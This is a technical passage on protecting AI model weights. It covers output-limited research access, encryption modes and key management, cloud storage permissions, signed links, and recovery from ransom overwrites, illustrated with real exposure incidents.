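Interpretability researchers study how a model works inside. They need its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The easiest way to get them is to load the weights on a machine they control. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research provides full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet the SL3 rules.

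Direct read access lets the researcher change an analysis every few minutes. It also means that an attacker with one stolen account, or one disgruntled researcher, can copy the whole model.

The alternative to giving researchers direct access to the weights is a service that runs approved code on the machine that holds them. The researcher submits a program, a reviewer checks what it can return, and only its results leave the machine. Someone who steals the researcher's account can read past results and submit programs for review, but can't open the weights file.

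The reviewer's job is harder than it looks. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight, which someone could run again and again until they had them all. Activations also contain information about the weights. In a simple layer, the model multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns:

$$y = Wx$$

Each output $y$ contains $n$ numbers and $W$ contains $n^2$, so reconstructing an arbitrary $W$ from these outputs alone takes at least $n$ of them. A limit on total output restricts both innocent and dishonest requests for activations, which a reviewer may not be able to tell apart.

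RAND therefore offers another option, in which researchers run any code they like on a server with a strict output limit. It suggests 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 128 layers and each layer produces 25,600 two-byte numbers per token. The activations for one token then take up about 6.6 MB, so the monthly quota covers about 150 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text. Researchers would have to do their analysis on the server and export averages, charts or small trained classifiers.

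RAND advises setting such limits on the assumption that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the weights in memory, which here means 200 GB. One researcher would need almost 17 years to extract that much. RAND gives 50 as an example of a limit on the number of accounts, and 50 researchers would need four months if they all cooperated or one attacker controlled all their accounts. RAND's rules elsewhere allow 100 people this kind of access, which would cut the time to two months. Someone should therefore also watch for many accounts using their full quota.

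For exploratory work, the output-limited server seems better than reviewing every program, because researchers change their code too often. Review makes more sense for a few stable functions that many people use. Researchers can also develop a method on an open-weight model, which has no secret weights to protect, and move to the restricted server once the method works. That won't help if the behaviour they want to study appears only in the newest model.

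Some projects will need unlimited output. For these, RAND allows at most 50 people direct access on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out storage devices. This costs more and is hard to scale.

### The cost to research

The main objection to segregation is that it slows research and leads researchers to find ways around it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that a developer can't simply lock the weights away, because they have to be on the research infrastructure for anyone to train new models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that many people end up with access because many teams take part in that training.

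There are signs of the workarounds too. RAND's description of SL2 allows for untracked copies of the weights that researchers have made on other servers so they could use them. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles to employees because they would otherwise depend on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles". The problem is apparently common enough to justify building a tool, although OpenAI doesn't say how well it worked.

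The clearest recent evidence that tighter security can slow research comes from OpenAI, which says that meeting its new security standards in 2026 caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work was first in line, so the delays also held up some research meant to reduce risk.

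This supports the objection only in part. OpenAI doesn't say how long the delay was, and the changes also included stronger sandboxes (isolated places to run untrusted code) and new network controls, so the delay from access segregation alone is unknown. OpenAI was also rebuilding a running research environment in a hurry after an attack, which is probably much more disruptive than setting the boundaries at the start.

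Dividing up knowledge is likely to hinder work more than restricting files does. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a practice at OpenAI called "tenting", which limits information about a project to approved team members and keeps each team's code, data and even conversations separate. A researcher outside a project could spend weeks repeating an experiment that has already failed within it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden from their two lowest levels of protection for research methods. At the top two, they expect protecting methods to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does, because methods are spread across people, documents and conversations.

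A developer can avoid much of the delay in file access by approving a training job's access before the job starts and saving human approval for rare actions, such as copying a whole checkpoint. A two-hour wait does little harm if the engineer has other work, but it wastes 2,000 accelerator-hours if 1,000 accelerators sit idle.

Some work won't fit the access rules. OpenAI said in 2024 that it sometimes allows exceptions and adds other controls to compensate. An exception should have an expiry date, because otherwise it tends to become the normal route. If researchers keep asking for the same exception, their access role is probably too narrow for their work.

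## Encryption at rest and who holds the keys

Encryption turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext that nobody can read without the right key. Encryption at rest does this for data on disks, in volumes and objects, and in backups. Encryption in transit covers data crossing a network and ends when the data arrives. Keeping data encrypted in use, while a processor works on it, is much harder. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several minutes per forward pass (one run through the model) for a fully encrypted model of only about 100 million parameters.

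Within minutes, a checkpoint can move from plaintext in the training job's memory, over an encrypted network connection, to ciphertext on a disk. The storage service usually decrypts it on arrival and encrypts it again with a different key, so a file encrypted "in transit and at rest" may be readable inside the service between those two steps.

### Four places to encrypt

| Where encryption happens | Where plaintext first appears when someone reads the file | Who can see it |
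|---|---|---|
| Drive | Where the drive connects to the server | The server's administrators and any program with permission to read the file |
| Volume or file system | In the memory of the machine that uses the volume | That machine's administrators and any program with permission to read the file |
| Storage service | Inside the service's own servers | The service's operator and anyone whose request the service accepts |
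| Client, before upload | In the memory of the program that has the key | That program and the administrators of its machine |

A self-encrypting drive encrypts and decrypts data in its own controller chip, so the software on the server needs no changes. The drive unlocks when the server starts, then decrypts every block the server reads until the power goes off. Many of these drives encrypt from the factory but stay unlocked until the owner sets a password, and until then a thief can read them like an unencrypted disk.

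With volume encryption, the operating system encrypts each block before sending it to the disk. If the disk is in a separate storage server, that server handles only ciphertext. In a cloud, the physical host running the customer's virtual machine may encrypt the blocks instead, in which case the cloud operator has access to the key.

A storage service can encrypt files as it writes them. AWS (Amazon Web Services) has done this by default for all new uploads to S3, its object storage service, since 5 January 2023. Users notice no difference because S3 also decrypts each file for anyone with permission to read it.

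With client-side encryption, the training job encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, and the storage service never receives the key. CryptoTensors, a file format designed by Zhu and colleagues, works this way. It extends Safetensors, a common format for model weights, and encrypts each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) with its own key. The hardest part is probably getting keys safely to every program that reads the file, which the developer still has to do. Zhu and colleagues simply assume a trustworthy key service.

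### Envelope encryption of one checkpoint

Envelope encryption uses two keys so that a large file, such as a 14 TB checkpoint, doesn't have to be sent to a key management service (KMS) to be encrypted. A data key, typically 32 bytes long, encrypts the file, and a key-encrypting key, which never leaves the KMS, encrypts the data key.

Suppose 1,000 processors each write 14 GB of the checkpoint to S3. For each file, the steps are roughly these:

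1. The training job sends the file over an encrypted connection, along with proof of its identity.
2. S3 checks that this identity may write to that location.
3. S3 asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS checks that the same identity may use the key-encrypting key.
4. The KMS generates a data key and returns it in two forms, plaintext and encrypted. The request goes into a log.
5. S3 encrypts the file with the plaintext data key and then removes that key from memory.
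6. S3 stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file.

After a crash, the job has to read the file back:

1. The job requests the file, and S3 checks that it may read it.
2. S3 sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, which checks that the job's identity may decrypt with the key-encrypting key.
3. The KMS decrypts the data key and returns it. The log entry shows which role made the request, which key it used and which file it wanted, as in the example in AWS's *How Amazon CloudTrail uses Amazon KMS*.
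4. S3 decrypts the file, removes the data key from memory and sends the contents to the job over an encrypted connection.

The second permission check guards against some mistakes. If an engineer accidentally makes a storage folder public, strangers still can't read the files, because they have no permission to use the key. An administrator can also stop new reads by disabling the key.

That separation is weaker for large uploads. Programs normally upload big files in parts, and for this AWS requires permission to decrypt as well as to generate data keys. A job that only writes checkpoints therefore also needs permission to decrypt them, so only the storage permissions can stop it from reading them.

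S3 also sends the KMS an encryption context, which by default is the file's full name. Decryption fails if someone presents the encrypted data key with a different name. The context stays in plaintext and appears in logs, so it shouldn't include a secret project name.

A customer can have S3 use one intermediate key for a whole bucket (a top-level container for objects), which AWS says reduces the cost of key requests by up to 99%. However, the encryption context then identifies only the bucket, so the KMS log no longer shows which file someone opened. Writing hourly checkpoints of 1,000 files takes only 24,000 key requests a day, so the detailed log is probably worth keeping for weights. The shared key makes more sense for a dataset of ten million small images. A thousand processors that all restart in the same second could still exceed AWS's limits on key requests per second. *Request quotas*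 describes these limits, and customers can ask AWS to raise most of them.

### Which attackers each placement stops

| Attacker | Drive | Volume or file system | Storage service | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | Yes, if the drive locks | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Thief with a stolen credential | No | No | Only if the account can't use the key | Yes, unless the credential also gives access to the key |
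| Compromised job | No | No | Not for files the job may read | Not for files whose keys the job can get |
| Malicious administrator | Only one who handles disks and nothing else | A storage administrator, but not the machine's own | A disk technician, but not someone who runs the service or edits key permissions | A storage administrator, but not someone who controls the keys or the job's machine |
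| State | Disk theft only | Disk theft and some attacks on the storage server | Disk theft only, if it can also break into the service | Attacks on storage, so it must go after the keys or a running machine |

If storage decrypts data automatically, encryption at rest stops someone who steals a disk but not someone who has a valid credential. It would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, who had access to Google's files through his job. A developer that reports "all weights encrypted" has therefore said little about whether it can stop the attackers it is most likely to face.

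Client-side encryption is stronger because it can require separate credentials for the storage and the key. This benefit disappears if both credentials are in the same configuration file. None of the four placements protects against a compromised job, since it can read plaintext in its own memory.

### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that generates and uses keys. Programs can send it data to decrypt, but they can't get a copy of the key. In a talk at *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kevin Lee and Samuel Waymouth of AWS said that the HSMs behind the company's Key Management Service meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware.

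A hardware security module (HSM) makes the key-encrypting key very difficult to steal but doesn't prevent its misuse. An attacker with permission to decrypt can still use the HSM to decrypt data keys. But each request must go through a service that logs it and can block later ones.

The KMS can't protect data keys once they leave it. AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that the service doesn't store or track them. Someone who has a file's ciphertext and its plaintext data key can decrypt the file anywhere, without contacting the KMS again. An alarm that counts key requests may not help much, because decrypting a 2 TB weights file can take just one request.

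### Hiding data and detecting changes

AES, the standard cipher for stored data, encrypts 16 bytes at a time. A mode of operation is a method for applying it to longer data. The two modes that matter most here are AES-XTS, which hides data, and AES-GCM, which also detects changes to it.

Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, list BitLocker, Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives among the systems that use XTS. It divides each disk sector, typically 4,096 bytes, into 16-byte blocks. For block $j$ in sector $N$, it first computes a value $T$ from the position and then uses $T$ to turn the plaintext $P$ into the ciphertext $C$:

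$$T = \alpha^j \cdot E_{K_2}(N), \qquad C = T \oplus E_{K_1}(P \oplus T)$$

Here $E$ is AES, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are two different keys, $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit (XOR), and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Because $T$ changes from block to block, the same 16 bytes encrypt differently in different places on the disk.

XTS ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so it fits in disk sectors that have no spare room. NIST gives this as the reason XTS is still useful. But it leaves no room for a tag, a short value that would reveal a change, and NIST (2010) says that XTS does not authenticate data. If an attacker alters one ciphertext block, it decrypts to 16 unpredictable bytes, or eight 16-bit weights, and no error appears. The attacker can also put back an older version of a block, which decrypts correctly.

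RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights "to ensure confidentiality and integrity" and, separately, using hardware-based encryption. A self-encrypting drive that uses XTS satisfies the second recommendation but only part of the first, because it provides confidentiality but not integrity.

XTS also gets weaker as one pair of keys encrypts more data. With $q$ blocks, the chance that two of them produce the same input to AES is roughly $q^2/2^{128}$. An attacker who finds two such blocks and can overwrite one of them could set the other to any chosen value. The chance is about $2^{-56}$ for 1 TiB (a tebibyte, about 1.1 TB) and $2^{-40}$ for 256 TiB. A draft of the industry standard that Brož and Sedláček examined limited the data encrypted with each key pair to between those two amounts. One day of hourly 14 TB checkpoints comes to about 306 TiB, so encrypting them all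 with one key pair would exceed even the higher limit.

Caps on the amount of data encrypted per key do nothing against someone who only steals the disk, and they may not be worth the extra complexity. They are becoming official anyway. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft that adopts the finished industry standard and includes these caps, with comments open until 16 October 2026.

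### Splitting a large file for AES-GCM

GCM encrypts plaintext by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits derived from the key and a nonce, a number that must be used only once with that key. It also computes a tag, usually 16 bytes long. If anyone changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

One GCM message can hold at most $2^{39}-256$ bits, 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. The limit comes from the standard, Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007), and the software patch *cipher: limit plaintext length supplied to AES-GCM* cites it as the reason for checking input length. A 2 TB checkpoint or weights file therefore needs at least 30 messages.

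Smaller chunks are more practical. A program shouldn't use any part of a message until it has checked the tag, and few programs can set aside 64 GiB of memory to wait. With chunks of 64 MiB, the number of chunks is

$$\frac{2\times10^{12}}{64\times2^{20}} \approx 29{,}800$$

Each chunk adds a 16-byte tag and, if the program stores it, a 12-byte nonce. Across 2 TB, these add up to about 0.83 MB, which is negligible. A full 14 TB checkpoint would have about 208,600 chunks.

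If a program uses the same key and nonce for two plaintexts $P_1$ and $P_2$, both get the same stream of bits $S$, and the stream cancels out:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (P_1 \oplus S) \oplus (P_2 \oplus S) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

If a group encrypts a public open-weight model and its own fine-tuned version with the same key and nonces, anyone with both ciphertexts can download the public weights and calculate the private ones. Repeated nonces can also let an attacker forge authentication tags. *AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026) warns that nonce reuse has serious consequences for both confidentiality and integrity.

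A counter guarantees different nonces as long as nothing resets it. A training job that crashes and starts counting from zero again would repeat them all. Gueron notes that tracking counters is burdensome or error-prone in many systems, which often pick random nonces instead. With random 96-bit nonces, the chance of any repeat among $n$ chunks is about $n^2/2^{97}$. Hourly 14 TB checkpoints produce about 5 million chunks a day, so after a year under one key the chance would be about one in 47 billion. Generating a new data key for every file is even simpler, because the chunk numbers can then serve as nonces.

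A tag protects the contents of its chunk but not necessarily the chunk's place in the file. If the nonce is stored with each chunk, an attacker who can write to the storage could swap two chunks or drop the last one, and every remaining tag would still match. GCM can also compute the tag over additional authenticated data, which isn't encrypted but can't be changed without detection. The program should include the file's identity, the chunk number and the total number of chunks in this data. If it then requests chunk 7 and receives chunk 8, decryption fails.

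This doesn't catch an attacker who replaces the whole file with an older version, because everything in the old file is valid. The reader needs a separate record of which version is current.

CryptoTensors protects the order of tensors with a signed header that lists each tensor's position and tag, so rearranging them breaks the signature. The header is readable so that existing software can find each tensor. Zhu and colleagues call the names, shapes and number formats in it non-sensitive, which is fair for a fine-tuned open-weight model. But if the architecture is secret, a rival could learn a good deal about the design from those shapes.

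NIST is also revising GCM. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) describes plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits and proposes a wider version with 192-bit nonces, which would make randomly chosen nonces safe for far more messages. As of June 2026, there was no draft text.

### Changing and destroying keys

One way to rotate (replace) keys is rewrapping, which decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with a new key-encrypting key. This changes a few dozen bytes, whatever the size of the file. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) announced such an operation in January, and AWS's *UpdateObjectEncryption* says the operation can switch existing objects to a different customer-managed key without moving the data.

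Re-encrypting creates a new data key and processes the whole file again, which takes hours for a 14 TB checkpoint.

Rewrapping the data key is enough when a key-encrypting key reaches the end of its planned use or a project moves to a different team. It doesn't help if the data key has leaked, because the file is still encrypted with that key. Re-encrypting the file with a new data key protects the stored copy, but a thief who already has the old ciphertext and the leaked key can still read the old copy. Backups may contain data keys wrapped under the old key-encrypting key, so the developer has to find and rewrap those before disabling the old key-encrypting key.

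Destroying a key can delete data that is hard to find. If every copy of a checkpoint depends on one key-encrypting key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including any on a forgotten backup tape. This works only if nobody has kept the plaintext, a data key or a backup of the key-encrypting key. Destroying a key shared with other checkpoints would make those unreadable too, so it is sensible to use a separate key-encrypting key for each model or each group of records with the same deletion date.

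### Who should hold the key

| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | No work, and little risk of losing the key | The customer gets no separate say over who uses the key |
| Customer-managed, in the provider's KMS | The customer sets key permissions, keeps a log and can disable the key | A mistake can lock the customer out, and the provider still runs the hardware |
| Externally held | The customer can cut off the provider's use of the key | An outage stops work, and a lost key may be gone for good |

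With the first two arrangements, the provider keeps the key safe and available. AWS stores several encrypted copies of each standard key and commits to 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

According to AWS, a customer who uses an external key store is responsible for keeping the keys available. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) has to contact the customer's key manager, and Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* says each request has to finish within 250 milliseconds. HyTrust's *KeyControl Vault and AWS XKS (HYOK) Limitations* cites Amazon's advice to keep the round trip under 35 milliseconds. A network fault between AWS and the key manager could therefore leave a thousand accelerators unable to load a checkpoint.

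AWS expects only a small percentage of customers to want external keys and says the added burden and risks will usually outweigh the perceived security benefits. It has a commercial interest in customers trusting its own key service, but the advice seems right for most of them. With server-side encryption, S3 handles the plaintext data key and the plaintext file during each request, wherever the key-encrypting key is stored. An external key therefore doesn't hide a file from the provider while a job is reading it, but it does let the customer stop future access, for example if a court orders the provider to hand over files.

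Only client-side encryption keeps the storage provider from seeing the plaintext. If that provider also rents out the accelerators, the weights will still be in plaintext in its machines' memory unless a trusted execution environment protects them.

S3 also lets customers send their own encryption key with every request. An attacker with write access could use this option to replace files with copies encrypted under a key that only the attacker has. Since April 2026, AWS has disabled the option by default on new buckets, according to its *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*. Customers whose applications need it have to turn it on.

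If a group loses the only key to an encrypted model, it loses the model, because no one can guess a 256-bit key and a backup of the ciphertext is unreadable without it. A group that holds its own keys should therefore keep copies in at least two places and regularly practise restoring a file with them. It can also split a recovery key among five people so that any three can rebuild it, which protects against the loss or theft of a single share.

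For most groups, customer-managed keys in the provider's KMS are probably the best choice. They add a second permission check without making the customer run its own HSMs. Client-side encryption makes the most sense for archived weights and off-site backups, which few programs need to read.

### What encryption costs in speed

Encryption itself is fast on modern processors. Zhu and colleagues tested CryptoTensors with AES-GCM on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Saving a model with encryption took about 60% longer on average. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption accounted for 0.046 of the additional 0.21 seconds, and most of the rest was spent copying data in memory.

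At that rate, a processor with 14 GB of a checkpoint to save would spend about two seconds encrypting it, or about ten seconds including the copying. For a job that saves once an hour, ten seconds is a delay of under 0.3%. These figures are a rough guide because the hardware would differ.

The 32-billion-parameter model took 108 seconds to load instead of 21 in Transformers, a common software library for running models, and 112 seconds instead of 8 in vLLM, which is built for serving many users. The paper gives an average slowdown of about eight times in vLLM, but its measurements range from 6 to 20 times. Once loaded, the model generated text at nearly the same speed as before.

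The vLLM comparison probably overstates the relative slowdown from encryption after a fresh start. The files were on an ordinary hard disk, which can't supply 61 GiB in eight seconds, so the operating system had probably kept them in memory from an earlier run. Reading them from the disk at 250 MB per second would take over four minutes, and the same extra 104 seconds would add about 40% to that time. The delay still matters to a service that has to start more copies of a model when demand spikes.

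Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only part of a model. In their experiment, encrypting 10% of the tensors made saving the model take about 5% longer, and they argue that protecting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts gives strong confidentiality. But they chose the tensors at random and measured only time and memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether a thief could repair the model from the unencrypted 90%. Until someone tests that, developers who need to encrypt their weights should encrypt all of them.

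## Object storage and accounts in public clouds

A cloud storage service decrypts a file for any request it accepts, so the safety of weights on a public cloud depends mainly on which requests the service accepts. The rules that determine this are set in several places, and an administrator who checks only one place can easily be wrong about who has access.

### One request for a weights file

According to AWS (2025), a request is refused by default unless a policy (a written access rule) explicitly allows it, and a single explicit deny overrides every allow. The exception to this default is an account's root user, its original login, which starts with full access.

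An AWS account is a container for resources with its own administrators. The nearest equivalents are a subscription in Azure and a project in Google Cloud. Suppose the trillion-parameter model's inference service runs in one account and asks for a file of released weights in another. The request has to pass five checks:

1. The identity policy (Azure role assignment, Google IAM allow policy) must let the service's role read files of that model version.
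2. The bucket policy (Azure role assignment on the container, Google allow policy on the bucket) must also allow that role, because the request comes from a different account.
3. Organisation-wide limits must not rule the request out. A service control policy limits what identities in the service's account can do, and a resource control policy limits what anyone can do to resources in the weights account. (Azure Policy and Google's organisation policies are the nearest equivalents, though they mainly limit how people configure resources. Google's deny policies apply to individual requests.)
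4. A network condition in the bucket policy denies any request that doesn't arrive through the service's private endpoint (Azure private endpoint and storage firewall, Google VPC Service Controls).
5. The key policy (Azure Key Vault or Google Cloud KMS permissions) must let the role decrypt with the key that protects the file.

AWS searches all the applicable policies for a deny before it looks for the required allows, so it doesn't work through them in this order.

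If a thief copies the service's token and uses it on a laptop, the request passes the first three checks because the identity is genuine, but it fails the fourth. A request from an intruder inside the running service passes all five.

To read an object encrypted with a customer-managed key, a caller to S3 needs permission to use the key as well as access to the object. Azure Storage and Google Cloud Storage use the key under the storage service's own identity, so anyone who passes the storage checks gets the plaintext. The customer can still disable the key for everyone, but if the storage permissions are wrong, no second check protects the data.

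Putting the service and the weights in the same account would also remove a check. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains that an allow from either the identity policy or the bucket policy is then enough if nothing denies the request. A reviewer who lists only each researcher's own permissions would miss a bucket policy that names a researcher directly. Key policies are stricter because they must always allow access themselves.

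AWS also offers permissions boundaries, which limit what a user or role can do. But if a bucket policy in the same account grants access directly to a named user, the grant works even when the user's boundary doesn't include it. An explicit deny does block that access, so any rule that must hold regardless of what other policies allow, such as "no reads from outside our network", should be written as a deny.

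### Separate accounts for separate jobs

A developer could divide the project among five accounts:

| Account | Contents | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Collected and tokenised datasets | Data pipeline | Data engineers; training jobs, tokenised copy only |
| Training | Checkpoints and configurations | Each training job, own run only | The same job |
| Released weights | Final weights | Release job, after approval | Inference service |
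| Logs | Access records from the other accounts | Logging services, add only | Security team |
| Backups | Locked copies | Backup job, add only | Restore job, after approval |

An administrator of the training account can then do a lot of damage there but can't erase the record of it or the backups. None of this data should be in the organisation's management account, because AWS's organisation-wide limits don't apply to that account.

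Keys need different administrators from data here too, because someone who runs both can decrypt everything.

Private endpoints let machines reach storage without crossing the public internet. Creating one doesn't close the public route, so the bucket policy still needs the deny in the fourth check. The endpoint also needs its own policy listing the buckets machines can reach through it. Without that list, a compromised job could copy weights to an outsider's bucket on the same cloud, much as Linwei Ding moved Google's files to his personal account at Google.

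Five accounts mean more policies to write and more chances to get one wrong. For a university group with one dataset, two accounts are probably enough, one for work and one for backups.

### Storage left open to everyone

*19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN counted 535,480 cloud buckets whose contents anyone could list in March 2026. The researchers sorted files by name and type, so the total includes buckets that their owners meant to be public. But the buckets also contained about 685,000 credential files, most of which were probably exposed by accident.

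In 2026, one such error exposed the data of people using 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The company had left an Azure storage container open to the public. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 TB, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews' researchers found the container in early August, and it was closed a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Nobody outside the company knows how long it had been open or whether anyone else copied the files. Encryption at rest, which TechRadar says the storage lacked, would not have prevented the exposure.

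An organisation-wide block would stop engineers from accidentally making a storage bucket public, and the attempt would return an error. AWS can apply its S3 Block Public Access setting to every account in an organisation. Azure Policy can forbid anonymous access, and Google has a similar setting called public access prevention. The AWS setting still allows a bucket policy that names a specific outside account, so a resource control policy should also deny access to identities from outside the organisation.

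These settings cover only the cloud's own storage service. In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz found an exposed database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plaintext. Anyone on the internet had full control of it without logging in, so they could have read, changed or deleted the records. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

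DeepSeek's database ran on a server with open network ports, so no bucket setting would have protected it. It lacked a login and a private network. Closing the database didn't invalidate the exposed keys, so anyone who had copied them could keep using them until DeepSeek replaced them. Wiz doesn't say whether DeepSeek did.

Content systems outside the cloud account can also expose files publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because its content management system made uploads public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

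### Signed links and shared-access tokens

Researchers often need to give a file to someone who has no account with their organisation. They can do this with a signed link, which works without a login for anyone who has it. AWS calls these links presigned URLs, Google calls them signed URLs, and Azure's version is a URL with a shared access signature (SAS).

To make an Azure link, a program lists the resource, the permitted operations and the expiry time, then computes a signature $s$ from them with a secret key $k$:

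$$s = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{resource},\ \text{permissions},\ \text{expiry})$$

An HMAC is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. Azure recomputes it when a request arrives and refuses the request if the result differs, so a recipient can't change the link's expiry date. But the user's own computer generates the original checksum, so Azure has no record that the link exists, and an administrator can't list the links in circulation.

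The most dangerous version is the account SAS, a link signed with the storage account's main key. It can cover every file in the storage account, allow any operation and stay valid for decades. The owner can revoke it only by replacing that key, which also revokes every other link signed with the key, including those that partners are using legitimately.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes how a Microsoft research team made this mistake while publishing image-recognition models. The team's GitHub instructions included a link with an account SAS that opened the whole storage account. Besides the public models, the account held 38 TB of private data, including two employees' workstation backups containing passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link first appeared in July 2020. When it expired in October 2021, someone replaced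 it with one valid until 2051.

The link also gave write access, so an attacker could have replaced the public models with files that ran malicious code when other researchers loaded them. In 2023, Trend Micro found that overly permissive SAS tokens could similarly have let attackers replace releases of Microsoft's PC Manager software.

Wiz reported the exposure on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft (2023) says no customer data was exposed. Its scanner had found the link earlier, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft fixed that fault and extended GitHub's scanning to catch SAS tokens with excessive permissions or lifetimes.

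Microsoft says there was no security issue in the SAS feature, while Wiz blames the feature's lack of monitoring and central management. Wiz sells tools that find such tokens, but its criticism seems fair. The link was so broad because of an employee's error, but the feature's design helps explain why it lasted almost three years.

Microsoft recommends limiting a link to the files and permissions needed and having it expire within an hour. At one gigabit per second, about 450 GB can be downloaded in an hour, so someone downloading 2 TB of weights would need new links during the transfer. Issuing them is easy to automate because the weights are already split into many files.

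Azure offers safer kinds of shared access signature (SAS) link. A service SAS can refer to a rule kept in Azure, called a stored access policy, and deleting the rule disables every link that depends on it. A user delegation SAS is tied to a person's or program's identity and lasts at most seven days. An organisation can turn off links signed with account keys and still allow user delegation links.

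AWS and Google also cap their current signed links at seven days. An AWS link normally covers one operation on one file, and S3 checks the signer's permissions each time someone uses it, so removing the signer's access disables the link. AWS doesn't keep a list of signed links either, but the network condition on the weights bucket also applies to signed links, so a leaked link wouldn't work for an outsider.

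That condition would also block legitimate outside recipients. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for external sharing, which solves both problems. If Microsoft's team had used one, even a link that granted full control until 2051 would have exposed only the public models.

### Recovering from deletion and ransom

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025) reported ransom attacks on two organisations that kept data in S3. The attackers had obtained AWS access keys that could read and write files. They used S3's option for customer-supplied encryption keys to overwrite files with encrypted versions, set the files to be deleted within seven days and demanded payment. AWS doesn't keep customer-supplied keys, and its logs contain only an HMAC of the key, from which the key can't be recovered.

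Halcyon sells ransomware protection, but AWS confirmed the pattern. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes a rise in this kind of overwriting and attributes it to stolen long-term access keys. AWS added automatic defences and says they stopped "a high percentage of attempts", but it gives no figure. It also says it can't reliably tell an attacker with valid credentials from the customer.

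The April 2026 block on customer-supplied keys also covers some existing buckets. But if any bucket in an account contained a file encrypted that way, AWS left all the account's existing buckets unchanged, so their owners have to block the option themselves. An attacker who can overwrite files can usually ruin them in other ways, so this setting matters less than short-lived credentials and a copy that the attacker can't change or delete.

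Versioning is the simplest way to keep a recoverable copy of a file. When it is on, S3 keeps the old version if someone overwrites the file, and an ordinary deletion only hides the file. But an identity with permission to delete old versions or change the bucket's automatic deletion rules can still remove them.

Write-once retention protects stored data from being deleted or overwritten for a set period. Under S3 Object Lock in compliance mode, nobody, including the root user, can delete a locked version before its retention period ends. Governance mode lets users with a special permission delete it early. Azure calls its equivalent immutable storage, and Google offers retention locks.

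Locking every checkpoint is expensive. Hourly 14 TB checkpoints kept for 30 days would take up about 10,000 TB, which would cost about $200,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Locking only one checkpoint a day would cost about $8,400 a month, and an attacker who destroyed all the unlocked checkpoints would set the developer back by at most a day of training.

Locking backups that contain personal data is harder, because a person may have a right to have their records deleted before the lock expires. Destroying the encryption key makes the locked data unreadable, but an attacker could ruin a backup the same way. Backups should therefore use a key held in the backup account and controlled by that account's own administrators. AWS also waits at least seven days before deleting a key, which gives someone time to cancel the deletion if an alarm reaches them.

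### When replication moves data out

S3 replication copies each new file to another bucket, which can be in a different account or region. It is a convenient way to fill a backup account, but it also copies corrupted checkpoints, so the destination needs versioning too.

Replication can also bypass the controls on the original data. The source bucket's policy doesn't apply to the copy, so weights that only one service can read may end up in a bucket that a whole department can read. S3 makes the copy itself, without using the training job's network connection, so limits on that connection don't apply. Someone who can't open any checkpoint but can edit the replication settings and assign a role with sufficient permissions could have S3 send all later checkpoints elsewhere.

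Permission to change replication settings should be granted as rarely as permission to read weights. An organisation-wide policy can reserve it for the deployment pipeline and deny writes to buckets outside the organisation. The role that S3 uses for replication should be allowed to write only to the backup bucket. Azure lets owners forbid replication to another organisation's storage.

### What the customer can't check

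Under AWS's shared responsibility model, the provider secures the hardware and the storage service's software, and the customer manages permissions, credentials and bucket settings. AWS placed the ransom attacks in the "customer domain" because the attackers used valid credentials and did not exploit a flaw in S3.

A customer can test the controls it configures, for instance by trying to read a weights file from an unapproved laptop and confirming that S3 denies the request. It can't inspect the software that enforces those controls, verify that the provider has erased every physical copy of a deleted file, or be sure that its logs show everything the provider's staff did. Providers publish outside auditors' reports, which are useful evidence that controls existed during the period audited. A customer that doesn't want to rely on these reports for the protection of data in memory needs a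 trusted execution environment.

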